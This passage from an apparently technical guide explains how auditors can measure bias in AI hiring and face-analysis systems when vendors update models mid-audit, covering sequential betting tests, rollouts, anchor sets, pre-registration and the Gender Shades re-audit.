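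1. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and, before each pair, chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½.
2. If only A passes, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only B passes, it is multiplied by 1 − λ. If the two decisions match, it stays the same.
3. The auditor rejects equal treatment if the money ever reaches $20.

As long as the model treats the groups equally at each moment, no betting strategy has an expected profit, even if the shared pass rate changes. The chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can check the results after every pair. With the 60 and 35 discordant pairs of the earlier example, a constant stake of 0.25 would have turned $1 into about $28. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results arrive, but if the gap reverses, the bettor still loses money until the stake changes sign.

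### An update between the two members of a pair

If the auditor sends one pair at a time, seconds apart, a sudden update can split at most one pair. But programs often send many requests at once to save time, and an update could then split every pair in progress.

In the example, a split pair contributes −6 points on average if A went first and +7 if B did. Random order makes both equally likely, so the expected contribution is +0.5, halfway between the two versions' gaps. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* gives the same reason for randomizing the order of treatments in cross-over trials. If A always went first, 50 split pairs out of 1,000 would lower the measured gap by about 0.3 points. That is a small error for a large audit, but random order avoids it with no downside.

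### Gradual rollouts

Software companies commonly release features gradually, so there is no single moment of change. *SQR* (2018) reports that experiments at LinkedIn in 2015 increased traffic in an average of four steps, and that most of the common intermediate steps took about six days each. Those were website features, and an AI vendor's schedule may be quite different, but a rollout at that pace would last longer than many audits.

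If the vendor sends each request to version 2 with probability q, regardless of whom the request is about, both members of a pair have the same chance of reaching it, and the expected gap is (1 − q)·g₁ + q·g₂. If the vendor raises q from 5% to 25%, 50% and finally 100%, and the auditor sends 250 interleaved pairs at each step, version 2 handles 45% of requests and the measured gap is +0.65 points. An auditor who sent group A's inputs during the first two steps and group B's during the last two would measure −3.25 points.

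Random routing also prevents the auditor from separating the versions by date, because both answer requests every day until the final step. Unless the response carries a version identifier, the auditor may be able to estimate only the mixture. Random routing also splits pairs between versions, 18% of them when q is 10% and half when q is 50%. These split pairs don't bias the gap, but they tend to add discordant decisions, so the auditor needs more pairs for the same precision.

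Split pairs do bias the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose two members get different answers. Suppose names have no effect, each version always gives the same answer to the same résumé, and the two versions disagree about 15% of résumés. Halfway through the rollout, 7.5% of pairs will get different decisions, and an auditor who reports flip rates would count all of them as effects of the name. Medical audits often use this measure. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% when a patient's gender is changed in emergency triage. It also says that researchers rarely compare the flip rate with a baseline of how often answers change when the input stays the same, and that most of them test endpoints whose version isn't fixed. To measure that baseline during a rollout, an auditor has to send repeated copies of the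 same input at the same times as the pairs.

### Routing by account or region

A vendor may also choose the version by account, region or cloud provider. One account then gets the same version every time, so an interleaved audit measures that version's gap, with no averaging across versions. The result may not apply to customers who get a different version.

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 affected some customers much more than others. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and that the faults affected each differently. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it affected 16% of requests at its worst, but the peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.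 An auditor testing Claude through Google would almost certainly have missed a fault that many of Anthropic's other customers encountered.

*Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) explains that the routing was also "sticky", so a session that went to the wrong servers kept going there. This is dangerous if the auditor uses separate sessions or accounts for the two groups, perhaps to get around a limit on requests. Suppose 16% of sessions go to version 2 and stay there. Two sessions will then land on different versions 27% of the time. When they do, every pair in the audit will be split in the same direction, and the gap in the running example will be −6 or +7 points throughout. Randomizing the order or sending the two members seconds apart wouldn't help. An auditor who needs several accounts should therefore assign whole pairs to them at random.

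Changes can overlap as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that erased earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
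- On April 16, it added an instruction to write shorter answers. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline in quality. The API was not affected, but someone auditing the tool could have tested several configurations within seven weeks. Two testers working on the same day could also have tested different configurations if only one of them had left a session idle.

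### Prompts or groups tested in different weeks

Interleaving protects only the comparison within each pair. Suppose an auditor tests a bare prompt in the first week and finds a gap of +2 points. The vendor releases version 2 over the weekend. In the second week, the auditor adds a company description to the prompt and finds a gap of −1 point. The auditor may then attribute the reversal to the description instead of the update. Mixing the prompts in random order throughout the audit prevents this mistake.

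Adding a group later creates a similar problem. Suppose the auditor tests white and Black names in May on version 1 and in June on version 2, and they pass at the same rates as groups A and B in the example. In June the auditor adds Hispanic names, and version 2 passes them 57% of the time, the same rate as white names. Averaged over both months, white names pass 54.5% of the time, so Hispanic names appear to have a 2.5-point advantage.

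*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2021) studies the medical version of this problem. A platform trial adds new treatments while it is running, and researchers may want to compare a new treatment with control patients who joined before it was available. They can estimate how much results changed over time from another treatment that was present in both periods. In the audit, Black names would provide that estimate. Their pass rate rose by 8 points, so the auditor would raise the May rate for white names from 52% to 60%. With equal numbers of white and Black names in each month, the method gives this adjusted figure a weight of one quarter and the June figure three quarters. The estimated rate for white names is then 57.75%, and Hispanic names now appear to have a 0.75-point disadvantage.

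The adjustment is wrong because white names rose by 5 points, not 8. Bofill Roig and colleagues show that the method is unbiased only if the change over time is the same for every group on the scale the model uses. The method reduces the variance of the estimated control rate by 25% in this case, which may be worth the risk of bias in a trial where patients are scarce. But an auditor using an API can send the white names again in June.

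### A more lenient version

A gap in pass rates can also shrink because the new version passes more people, even if it penalizes one group exactly as much as before. Take the bell-curve scores from the earlier cutoff example, with every score in group B lowered by 0.1 standard deviations. If z is the distance from the passing score to group A's average, in standard deviations, the gap is:

Φ(z) − Φ(z − 0.1)

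| Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap | B's pass rate divided by A's | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 points | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 points | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 70% | 66.4% | 3.6 points | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 points | 0.98 | 1.19 |

The name changes the decision only for résumés within 0.1 standard deviations of the cutoff. Many résumés fall in that range when the cutoff is near the average, and few do when nearly everyone passes. If an update raises group A's pass rate from 50% to 90%, the gap falls from 4.0 points to 1.9 and the adverse impact ratio improves from 0.92 to 0.98, even though the penalty is the same. But group B's position gets worse when measured by rejections. Its members were 8% more likely to be rejected than group A's before the update, and are 19% more likely after it.

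The smaller gap helps applicants, since fewer of them lose an interview because of their names. But it doesn't show that the vendor made the model treat names more equally, and the gap could widen again if the next version is stricter or a customer raises the cutoff.

To separate leniency from the penalty, the auditor can convert each pass rate back into its z value. Group A's 90% and group B's 88.1% become 1.28 and 1.18, a difference of 0.1, as before the update. The same conversion widens the difference between Gao and colleagues' two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points, at a pass rate of 91%, corresponds to a penalty of about 0.13 standard deviations, which would produce a gap of about 5 points at a pass rate near 50%. GPT-4o mini's gap is near 0.6 points at a pass rate of 48%. This calculation assumes bell-shaped scores, which the auditor can't check from yes-or-no answers.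 If the API returns scores, the auditor can avoid this assumption by comparing the groups' average scores, because an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves that gap unchanged.

If the penalty is constant and scores vary equally in both groups, a change in leniency can alter the size of the gap but not its direction. Under the hiring model that Neumark analyzes, it can also reverse the direction if scores vary more in one group than in the other. In the earlier example without a penalty, the group with more varied scores had an advantage on weak résumés and an equal disadvantage on strong ones. An update that made the system two units more lenient would make the same weak résumés count as strong and reverse the gap.

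A gap can also close because one group does worse. If version 1 passes 52% of group A and 50% of group B, and the next version passes 50% of each, the gap disappears without any benefit to group B. For this reason, Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the change in the gap.

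## Repairing an audit interrupted by an update

An update partway through an audit splits it into two smaller audits. If the auditor interleaved the pairs and can date the update, each part still gives a valid estimate of the gap for one version, but a less precise one than the auditor planned.

### What to do when the system changes

The steps are the same whether the vendor announces the update or the check prompts detect it:

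1. Stop sending pairs but keep sending check prompts, since a rollout may still be in progress.
2. Find out whether the old version is still available, perhaps under a pinned name, and for how long.
3. Date the change using the vendor's changelog, any version identifiers in the responses and the check prompts.
4. Separate the pairs sent before the change from those sent after it, and set aside any sent too close to it to classify.
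5. Run the anchor set, a fixed set of pairs kept for this purpose, on the new version.
6. Decide whether to continue.
7. Report each version's gap separately, with its own number of pairs and confidence interval.

The changelog matters because the responses may not identify the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that Google's changelog of October 8, 2026 disclosed that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash were being redirected to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but nothing in the model's responses indicated this.

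The auditor doesn't need to know exactly when the update happened. If the auditor sends a pair every 10 seconds and a batch of check prompts every 10 minutes, about 60 pairs will fall between the last check that matched the old version and the first that didn't. Dropping 60 of 1,000 pairs reduces precision only slightly.

The decision in step 6 depends mainly on whether the old version still exists:

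| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The rollout is still in progress | Wait until the check prompts are stable. |
| The old version is still available | Finish the planned pairs on it first, because the vendor may withdraw it. Then audit the new version separately if customers use it. |
| The old version is gone, but the auditor already has enough pairs | Report its gap as a finished result. |
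| The old version is gone, and the auditor has too few pairs | Report the partial result with its wide interval, and start a full audit of the new version. |

The decision whether to stop the audit at the update should not depend on the gap measured so far. If the timing of the update had nothing to do with the results, 600 pairs sent before it are as good a sample as if the auditor had planned to send 600. But an auditor who looks at the gap after 600 pairs and stops because it is large may have stopped when the gap was inflated by chance. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the gap makes the decision.

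### Comparing the remedies

An auditor can plan ahead to limit the damage from an update or start again afterwards. The costs in the table assume an audit of 1,000 pairs, which comes to about $32 at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the audit into a few hours | None, if the vendor allows enough requests per minute | The gap of one version on one day |
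| Use a pinned version | None | The gap under that name, as long as the vendor doesn't change what it serves |
| Run complete small batches in sequence | Some planning | A separate gap for each version that handles enough pairs |
| Start again after the update | About $32 and the time for a second audit | The gap of the new version only |

Running the audit quickly is usually the best protection against an update. At one pair every 10 seconds, 1,000 pairs take just under three hours. At the average rate of updates that Chauvin and colleagues measured in 2025, the chance of one in that time is about 0.03%. The result doesn't cover the following month, so an auditor who wants to describe a whole period has to repeat the short audit.

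A pinned version offers weaker protection than its name suggests. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes a startup-investment audit that varied only the founder's name and university. The audit included a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, which received the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. The pattern of nine measured effects differed between the two dates by more than chance would explain. However, the 2025 log recorded only which model the program requested, not which one answered, so the evidence is imperfect.

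**Complete small batches** each contain every group, prompt and level of résumé quality in the planned proportions, like the waves that Kline and colleagues used. With ten batches of 100 pairs, an update after pair 640 leaves six complete batches before it, one mixed batch and three complete batches after it. The startup audit instead tested six business pitches in the same order on every model, so differences between pitches can't be separated from changes over time. But it repeated the full set of founder profiles 25 times for each pitch, which allowed a comparison of the first and second halves of a run. In one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage of founders from elite universities rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second.

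**Starting again** works for short audits but not for long ones. A 90-day audit of one endpoint, with a 19% chance of an update, takes an average of 1.2 attempts to finish without interruption. With eight endpoints and an 82% chance, it takes between five and six. Auditors who start again should still report the earlier attempt, because otherwise they could restart to discard an unwelcome result.

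A regulator might also order the vendor not to change the system during the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. They also examine a milder rule from earlier work, under which the vendor may update the model but must keep the same answers to the audit inputs. If there are enough inputs to reconstruct the model from its answers, this rule prevents any meaningful update too.

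### Testing whether the gap changed

In the two-version example, version 1 handles 600 pairs and has a gap of +2 points, and version 2 handles 400 and has a gap of −1 point. To find out whether the gap changed, the auditor should compare the two gaps directly:

z = (gap₁ − gap₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With 9.5% of pairs discordant, the standard errors are √(0.095 / 600), or 1.26 points, and √(0.095 / 400), or 1.54 points. The standard error of the change is therefore 1.99 points, and z is 3 / 1.99, or about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 0.9.

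Even if the true gaps differ by 3 points, an audit of this size has only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the number of independent pairs needed on each version is:

7.85 × 2 × 0.095 / 0.03² ≈ 1,650

Detecting a 3-point change in the gap between versions requires twice as many pairs per version as detecting a 3-point gap in a single version, because both gaps are uncertain. Since the auditor needs that many pairs for each of the two versions, the total is four times as large. With only 600 pairs from one version and 400 from the other, the smallest change the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting is about 5.6 points.

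A non-significant difference therefore doesn't justify pooling the two versions. In the example, an auditor who pooled whenever this test was non-significant would do so about two thirds of the time, and would then report an average near +0.8 points as if it described both versions.

Before pooling, the auditor should use an equivalence test to show that any change is too small to matter. In the example, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, so the auditor can't rule out a large fall. If the gap really is constant, the auditor needs about 1,800 pairs per version to show that it changed by less than 3 points, and about 4,100 to show that it changed by less than 2. In the GPT-4.1 comparison, equivalence tests ruled out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for five of the nine effects, but couldn't rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them, even with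 5,400 requests at each date.

An auditor who measures several gaps can also test them together. The GPT-4.1 comparison found a clear joint change in the nine effects (p = 0.005), but no individual change was significant after correcting for multiple testing and allowing for shared names. With such a result, the auditor can say that the pattern changed, but not which gap changed.

The comparison should use the original units rather than standard deviations. In the startup audit, the advantage of elite universities rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations from the older Mistral model to the newer one, even though it fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The standardized figure rose because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

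A gap can also move from one output to another. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its newer model did so 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the difference in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who compared only these amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

### Running the same pairs on both versions

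Sending the same pairs to both versions can reduce the number needed. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the difference between A and B on one version from the difference on the other, and averages the results. If ρ is the correlation between a pair's differences on the two versions, the number of pairs needed to detect a 3-point change becomes:

7.85 × 2 × 0.095 × (1 − ρ) / 0.03²

If half of the pairs that are discordant on one version are discordant in the same direction on the other, and none in the opposite direction, then ρ is about 0.5. The auditor then needs about 830 pairs per version instead of 1,650, and at the same prices the total cost falls from about $106 to $53.

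If pairs are discordant only because the model samples tokens at random, ρ is zero and reusing the pairs saves nothing. The auditor can check this by sending the same pairs to one version twice. If the differences barely correlate between those two runs, they are unlikely to correlate between versions.

An anchor set makes this comparison possible even if the vendor withdraws the old version without warning. The auditor should:

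- draw the anchor pairs at random from the same pool as the main pairs
- save their exact text and every setting
- run them at the start of the audit, so that the old version's answers are already on file
- run them a second time the same day, to measure ordinary variation
- run them again after every suspected update

The startup audit repeated its tests five weeks after the September 2026 run to measure ordinary variation. For GPT-4.1, four of the nine effects had changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks, but three had changed at most about twice as much. Five weeks is too long a gap for measuring ordinary variation, because the model may change in that time. Over the same five weeks, the elite-university advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model name stayed the same.

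An auditor with a small anchor set can detect only large changes. With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 8.6 points. An auditor with no anchor set, or only a small one, can resend the main pairs instead. In the two-version example, sending the first 600 pairs to version 2 would raise z for a 3-point change from 1.5 to about 2.4, assuming the same correlation. This works even when version 1 is no longer available, because its answers to those pairs are in the log.

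An anchor set can also show that a detected change was harmless. Chauvin and colleagues flagged one case where the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. They recommend using a cheap test to trigger a fuller investigation, and auditors can use the anchor set for that investigation.

### When the old version has been withdrawn

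Once the old version is gone, the auditor can't run more pairs on it. If version 1's 600 pairs give a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.5 points, the estimate of its gap will stay that uncertain. The auditor also can't test another group of names or try another prompt, even if the vendor objects that the original wording was unusual. Pairs from the new version can replace the missing ones only if the gap stayed the same, and the auditor doesn't know whether it did.

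This situation is common. Of the four models that *Auditing a Moving Target* tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Mistral gave three months' notice before it retired its model, although its policy was to give six.

The auditor can use the saved outputs to correct extraction mistakes, but has few other options. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run a copy, though without the vendor's hidden instructions and serving software. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle run an anchor set on a retired model. An outside auditor would need the company's cooperation to do this.

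### Tests for data that arrive continuously

An auditor who keeps checking the p-value of an ordinary significance test as data arrive will eventually find a significant result, even if there is no gap, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to be able to stop whenever the vendor updates the system.

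The betting test by Chugg and colleagues lets the auditor check the results after every pair without raising the false-positive rate above 5%. An imaginary bettor starts with $1, and the auditor rejects equal treatment if that ever grows to $20. For example, the bettor might always stake a quarter of its current money on A. If the first five pairs are "only A passes", "both pass", "only A passes", "only B passes" and "only A passes", the bettor has $1.25, $1.25, $1.56, $1.17 and $1.46 after each successive pair.

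The test doesn't necessarily need more pairs than an ordinary one. With the 2.5-point gap and 9.5% discordant share of the earlier 1,000-pair example, a bettor who knew the best stake would need roughly 900 pairs on average. In practice the bettor has to learn the stake from the results, which takes more pairs.

If the system can change, the exact null hypothesis matters. Let gₜ be the true gap when the auditor sends pair t. Chugg and colleagues test:

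- **Null hypothesis:** gₜ = 0 for every t.
- **Alternative:** from some point on, gₜ is never zero.

Neither hypothesis covers a gap that exists for a while and then disappears, and in that case the test may or may not reject.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the gap was nonzero at some time. It doesn't show when, how large the gap was, which version had it, or whether the current version has it. Suppose version 1 favors A, the bettor's money reaches $15, and then the vendor switches to version 2, which treats A and B equally. Every later bet is fair, but a bettor with $15 has up to a 75% chance of reaching $20 by luck. The auditor could then reject equal treatment while testing a version that has no gap.

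An update can also hide a gap. Suppose only A passes in 35 of version 1's 600 pairs and only B passes in 23. A constant stake of 0.25 on A turns $1 into $3.30. If only A passes in 17 of version 2's 400 pairs and only B passes in 21, continuing the same bet reduces the $3.30 to $0.35.

The simplest solution is to start again with $1 at each update and keep a separate account for each version. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways to combine such accounts. They study parallel streams of data, such as demographic groups, but an auditor can apply the same rules to successive versions. With two versions, the auditor can reject equal treatment if the larger account reaches $40, if the average reaches $20, or if the product reaches 20:

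| Account for version 1 | Account for version 2 | Largest (needs $40) | Average (needs $20) | Product (needs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $0.30 | $45, reject | $22.65, reject | 13.5, don't reject |
| $8 | $4 | $8, don't reject | $6, don't reject | 32, reject |

The product is better when both versions have a gap, and the other two rules are better when only one does. The auditor has to choose one rule in advance. A rejection based on the average or the product shows only that at least one version had a gap. To conclude that a particular version had one, the auditor needs that version's own account to reach $40.

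Requiring a gap of exactly zero is often too strict. Chugg and colleagues also describe a test that allows a tolerance. One bettor bets that A's advantage exceeds the tolerance, and another bets the same about B's. The auditor rejects if either bettor's money reaches $40. With a tolerance of 2 points and a stake of 0.25, each bettor loses 0.5% of their money on every pair whose two results are the same, so a gap only slightly above 2 points takes a very long time to detect. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests whether a gap stays within a tolerance, but for one fixed classifier, so an auditor would have to restart that test after an update.

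An auditor may care about the average gap instead of the gap at every moment. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, call the null hypothesis about the average weak and the one about every moment strong. For the weak one, they construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the average gap up to their respective times. They use it to compare two sources of forecasts for 25,165 baseball games without assuming that either source's accuracy stayed constant.

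In the two-version example, a gap of +2 points over 600 pairs on version 1 and a gap of −1 point over 1,200 pairs on version 2 average to zero, so the weak hypothesis is true and the strong one is false. A confidence sequence for the average therefore can't replace a separate result for each version.

Betting can also test whether a new version behaves differently from an old one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) sends the same prompts to both versions, scores the answers and bets on the difference in scores. The researchers retrained Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and measured how toxic its answers were. The test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 samples, and gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. An auditor with an anchor set could use the difference within each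 pair as the score. A rejection could then mean that the gap had changed, or only that the new version gave the two members of a pair different answers more often, in both directions.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

An auditor who has no changelog entry or check prompts, and instead looks for the date at which the measured gap seems to change, may find a change that never happened. If there are ten equal batches and the auditor compares the gap before and after each of the nine boundaries between them, at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time, even if the gap never changed.

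Statisticians sometimes call using the same data to choose a question and to answer it "double dipping". *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) notes that researchers can avoid it by testing only hypotheses they specified in advance. *TUNE* (2024) warns that comparing the data on either side of a detected change typically gives invalid p-values.

There are valid methods for an auditor who has estimated the date of an update by searching the audit data. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten, 2019) calculates how often chance would produce such a large difference, counting only datasets in which the search would have picked the same dates. The method assumes normally distributed data with a constant spread, so an auditor with yes-or-no decisions would first have to average them in batches. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint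 localization* (2025) provides a set of plausible dates after a monitoring test has raised an alarm, and the auditor could discard all the pairs sent on those dates.

It is better to estimate when the system changed without looking at the gap in pass rates between the names. Check prompts are suitable for this because their random errors are unrelated to the errors in the pairs. If the audit has no check prompts, the auditor can look for a jump in the overall pass rate, ignoring the names. A lucky run of passes raises the overall rate but doesn't systematically favor either name.

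### What to fix in advance

A pre-registered plan is a dated document, deposited before data collection, that states how the researcher will collect and analyze the data. For an audit that an update may interrupt, it should specify:

- the endpoint, and the version that the main result will describe
- the number of pairs, the content of each batch and the fewest pairs for which the auditor will report a version's gap
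- what counts as an update, including the alarm threshold for check prompts
- how to date an update, and how many pairs around it to discard
- the contents of the anchor set and when to run it
- the test for a changed gap, and the largest change that would still allow pooling
- the weights for any average across versions
- whether the auditor will test once at the end or continuously
- who decides whether to continue, and whether that person can see the gap

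The plan should also limit false positives across versions, since the auditor doesn't know how many versions there will be. One option is to test the first version at the 2.5% level, the second at 1.25%, and keep halving the level for each new version. The total chance of a false positive then stays below 5% however many updates the vendor releases. Chugg and colleagues used the same halving rule for repeated ordinary tests.

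If the auditor has to depart from the plan, the report should include both the planned and the revised analysis. The plan for the last round of the startup audit was kept in a dated local file and was not publicly registered. Before that round began, the plan named Gemini 3.8 Flash as the replacement for the redirected model. The final analysis changed the outcome measure, the way it allowed for shared names and the correction for multiple testing. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports the results for both outcome measures. The elite-university advantage was significant in 34 of 36 combinations of model and pitch with the planned measure and in 33 with the revised analysis, so the changes made little difference to the conclusion.

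## When the vendor changes the system in response to the audit

The updates discussed so far had nothing to do with the audit, but a vendor that learns of a bad result has a reason to change the system. The change may fix the problem, fix it only for inputs like the auditor's, or make it harder to find. The best-documented case is in face analysis, where three vendors released new versions after an audit and researchers then repeated the test.

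### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017, they sent the portraits to the three services and counted the errors.

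Every portrait in this audit showed a different person, so it was not a matched-pair test. It compared error rates between groups of people who also differed in face shape, hair and often lighting. To check whether picture quality explained the errors, the researchers looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++, close to those in the full set. For lighter-skinned men they were at most 1.6%. Picture quality was therefore not the main cause, but the audit couldn't separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of other differences that go with it. Muthukumar and colleagues later tried to do this with edited photographs.

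The researchers told the companies about the results privately before telling the public, as security researchers do with software flaws. They sent their findings to all three in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Data collection had ended seven months before the notice, so the vendors' response couldn't affect the first result. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

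For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) sent the same portraits to the new versions on August 21, 2018. They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, for the first time. In the table, the error gap is a service's error rate for its worst group minus its error rate for its best group. The four groups are darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

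| Service | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |

The benchmark includes about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified about 56 of them in 2017 and 4 in 2018, and IBM's misclassified about 94 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. These changes are too large to be due to chance, and they can't be due to differences between people because the same people appeared both times. The portraits worked like an anchor set, so the evidence that the services changed is stronger than the evidence about what caused the original errors.

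The re-audit left out portraits in which a service found no face, so a service that often fails to find darker faces would look better than it is. An auditor should report the share of missing answers for each group, including refusals when the system is a language model.

It is less clear that the audit caused the improvement. IBM wrote in early 2018, in a reply that MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reprints, that it had been working on its new version for nine months, so the work began well before the notice. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, had larger error gaps in 2018 than the three named companies. This suggests that naming companies helped, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Face++ had not replied to the researchers by February 6, 2018, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most, so a vendor that doesn't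 reply may still have changed its system.

### What Amazon's and IBM's replies refute

When the re-audit appeared in January 2019, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon Web Services, disputed it in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, and said that Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018.

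The objection doesn't refute the finding about August 2018, because customers at that time were using the version that the researchers tested. But a result from August couldn't show how the service behaved in January, so any claim in the present tense fails. Auditors can avoid this dispute by putting the test date in the main claim and rerunning part of the audit just before publication. Resending the 1,270 portraits here would have taken little time.

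Amazon also reported testing the newer version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and finding no significant difference in accuracy. With samples that large, the test would very likely have detected a 31-point difference. If the test was sound, it is good evidence that the newer version's accuracy on those images was much more even across groups. But Amazon gave no error rates or confidence threshold, and outsiders didn't have the images. The test also grouped people by ethnicity, whereas the audit grouped them by skin type, which varies widely within an ethnic group.

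Wood's third objection was that the audit tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and not facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. He is right that errors in one don't measure errors in the other. But the audit's 31% error rate for darker-skinned women was for gender classification, so the objection doesn't refute it. Amazon's report of zero false matches in a set of a million faces doesn't refute it either, because that result concerns facial recognition. Even for facial recognition, the result is incomplete, because a high threshold that prevents false matches can also reject many true ones.

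The reply also criticized the researchers for not stating their confidence threshold. Amazon recommends a 99% threshold when police use facial recognition. That setting reflects real use only if customers follow the recommendation, and a sheriff's office that used the service stated, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

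IBM's dispute with the researchers shows how much a confidence threshold can change the measured error rate. IBM rebuilt the benchmark, tested the new version of its service and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The re-audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted whichever gender had the higher confidence score.

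Both figures could be correct. Suppose the service was more than 99% confident about 173 of 270 women, and was wrong about 6 of those 173 and 40 of the other 97. IBM's method counts only the 173, which gives an error rate of 6 / 173, or 3.5%. Counting all 270 women gives 46 / 270, or 17.0%.

IBM's figure is relevant to customers who discard uncertain answers, but they would get no answer for 97 women, or 36%. IBM's reply doesn't refute the higher error rate for customers who use every answer. The discarded answers would probably be spread unevenly across groups, because in the 2017 audit IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but fell to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. To compare the two policies fairly, an auditor needs each group's error rate and share of discarded answers.

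### Whether the improvement was fitted to the benchmark

A vendor can fit a system to a benchmark in two ways. It can train on the benchmark's own inputs, which may help only on those 1,270 faces. Or it can add similar training data, which may help with official portraits but less with dark or blurred photographs.

The first is possible, but little evidence supports it. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company before the re-audit, but the portraits came from public websites, and the paper gave enough detail to rebuild the set, as IBM did. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, IBM's Ruchir Puri says that the new model wasn't specifically a response to the paper, but that IBM had addressed Buolamwini's questions, "including her benchmark".

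Puri also describes a training set of half a million images and a different neural network. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft expanded its training data across skin tones, genders and ages in June 2018. Changes this broad should also help with faces outside the benchmark, so at least part of the improvement was probably real, though nobody has measured how much. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the vendors may have fitted their models to the portraits and recommend testing the models on a separate balanced set.

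For example, suppose Microsoft's error rate had been 8% on 270 darker-skinned women from other parliaments, compared with 1.5% on the original portraits. Chance would rarely produce a 6.5-point difference, but the new portraits might be harder. The researchers could have ruled this out by splitting the benchmark at random in 2017 and keeping half unpublished and untested. The two halves would have been equally hard on average, so a better result on the published half would have suggested fitting.

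Researchers can no longer run this test on those services. IBM removed face detection from its public API in September 2019, according to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program*. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that Microsoft decided to retire its gender classifier in 2023. The League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. It has promised to release the services' original responses, so researchers could still check the 2017 calculations.

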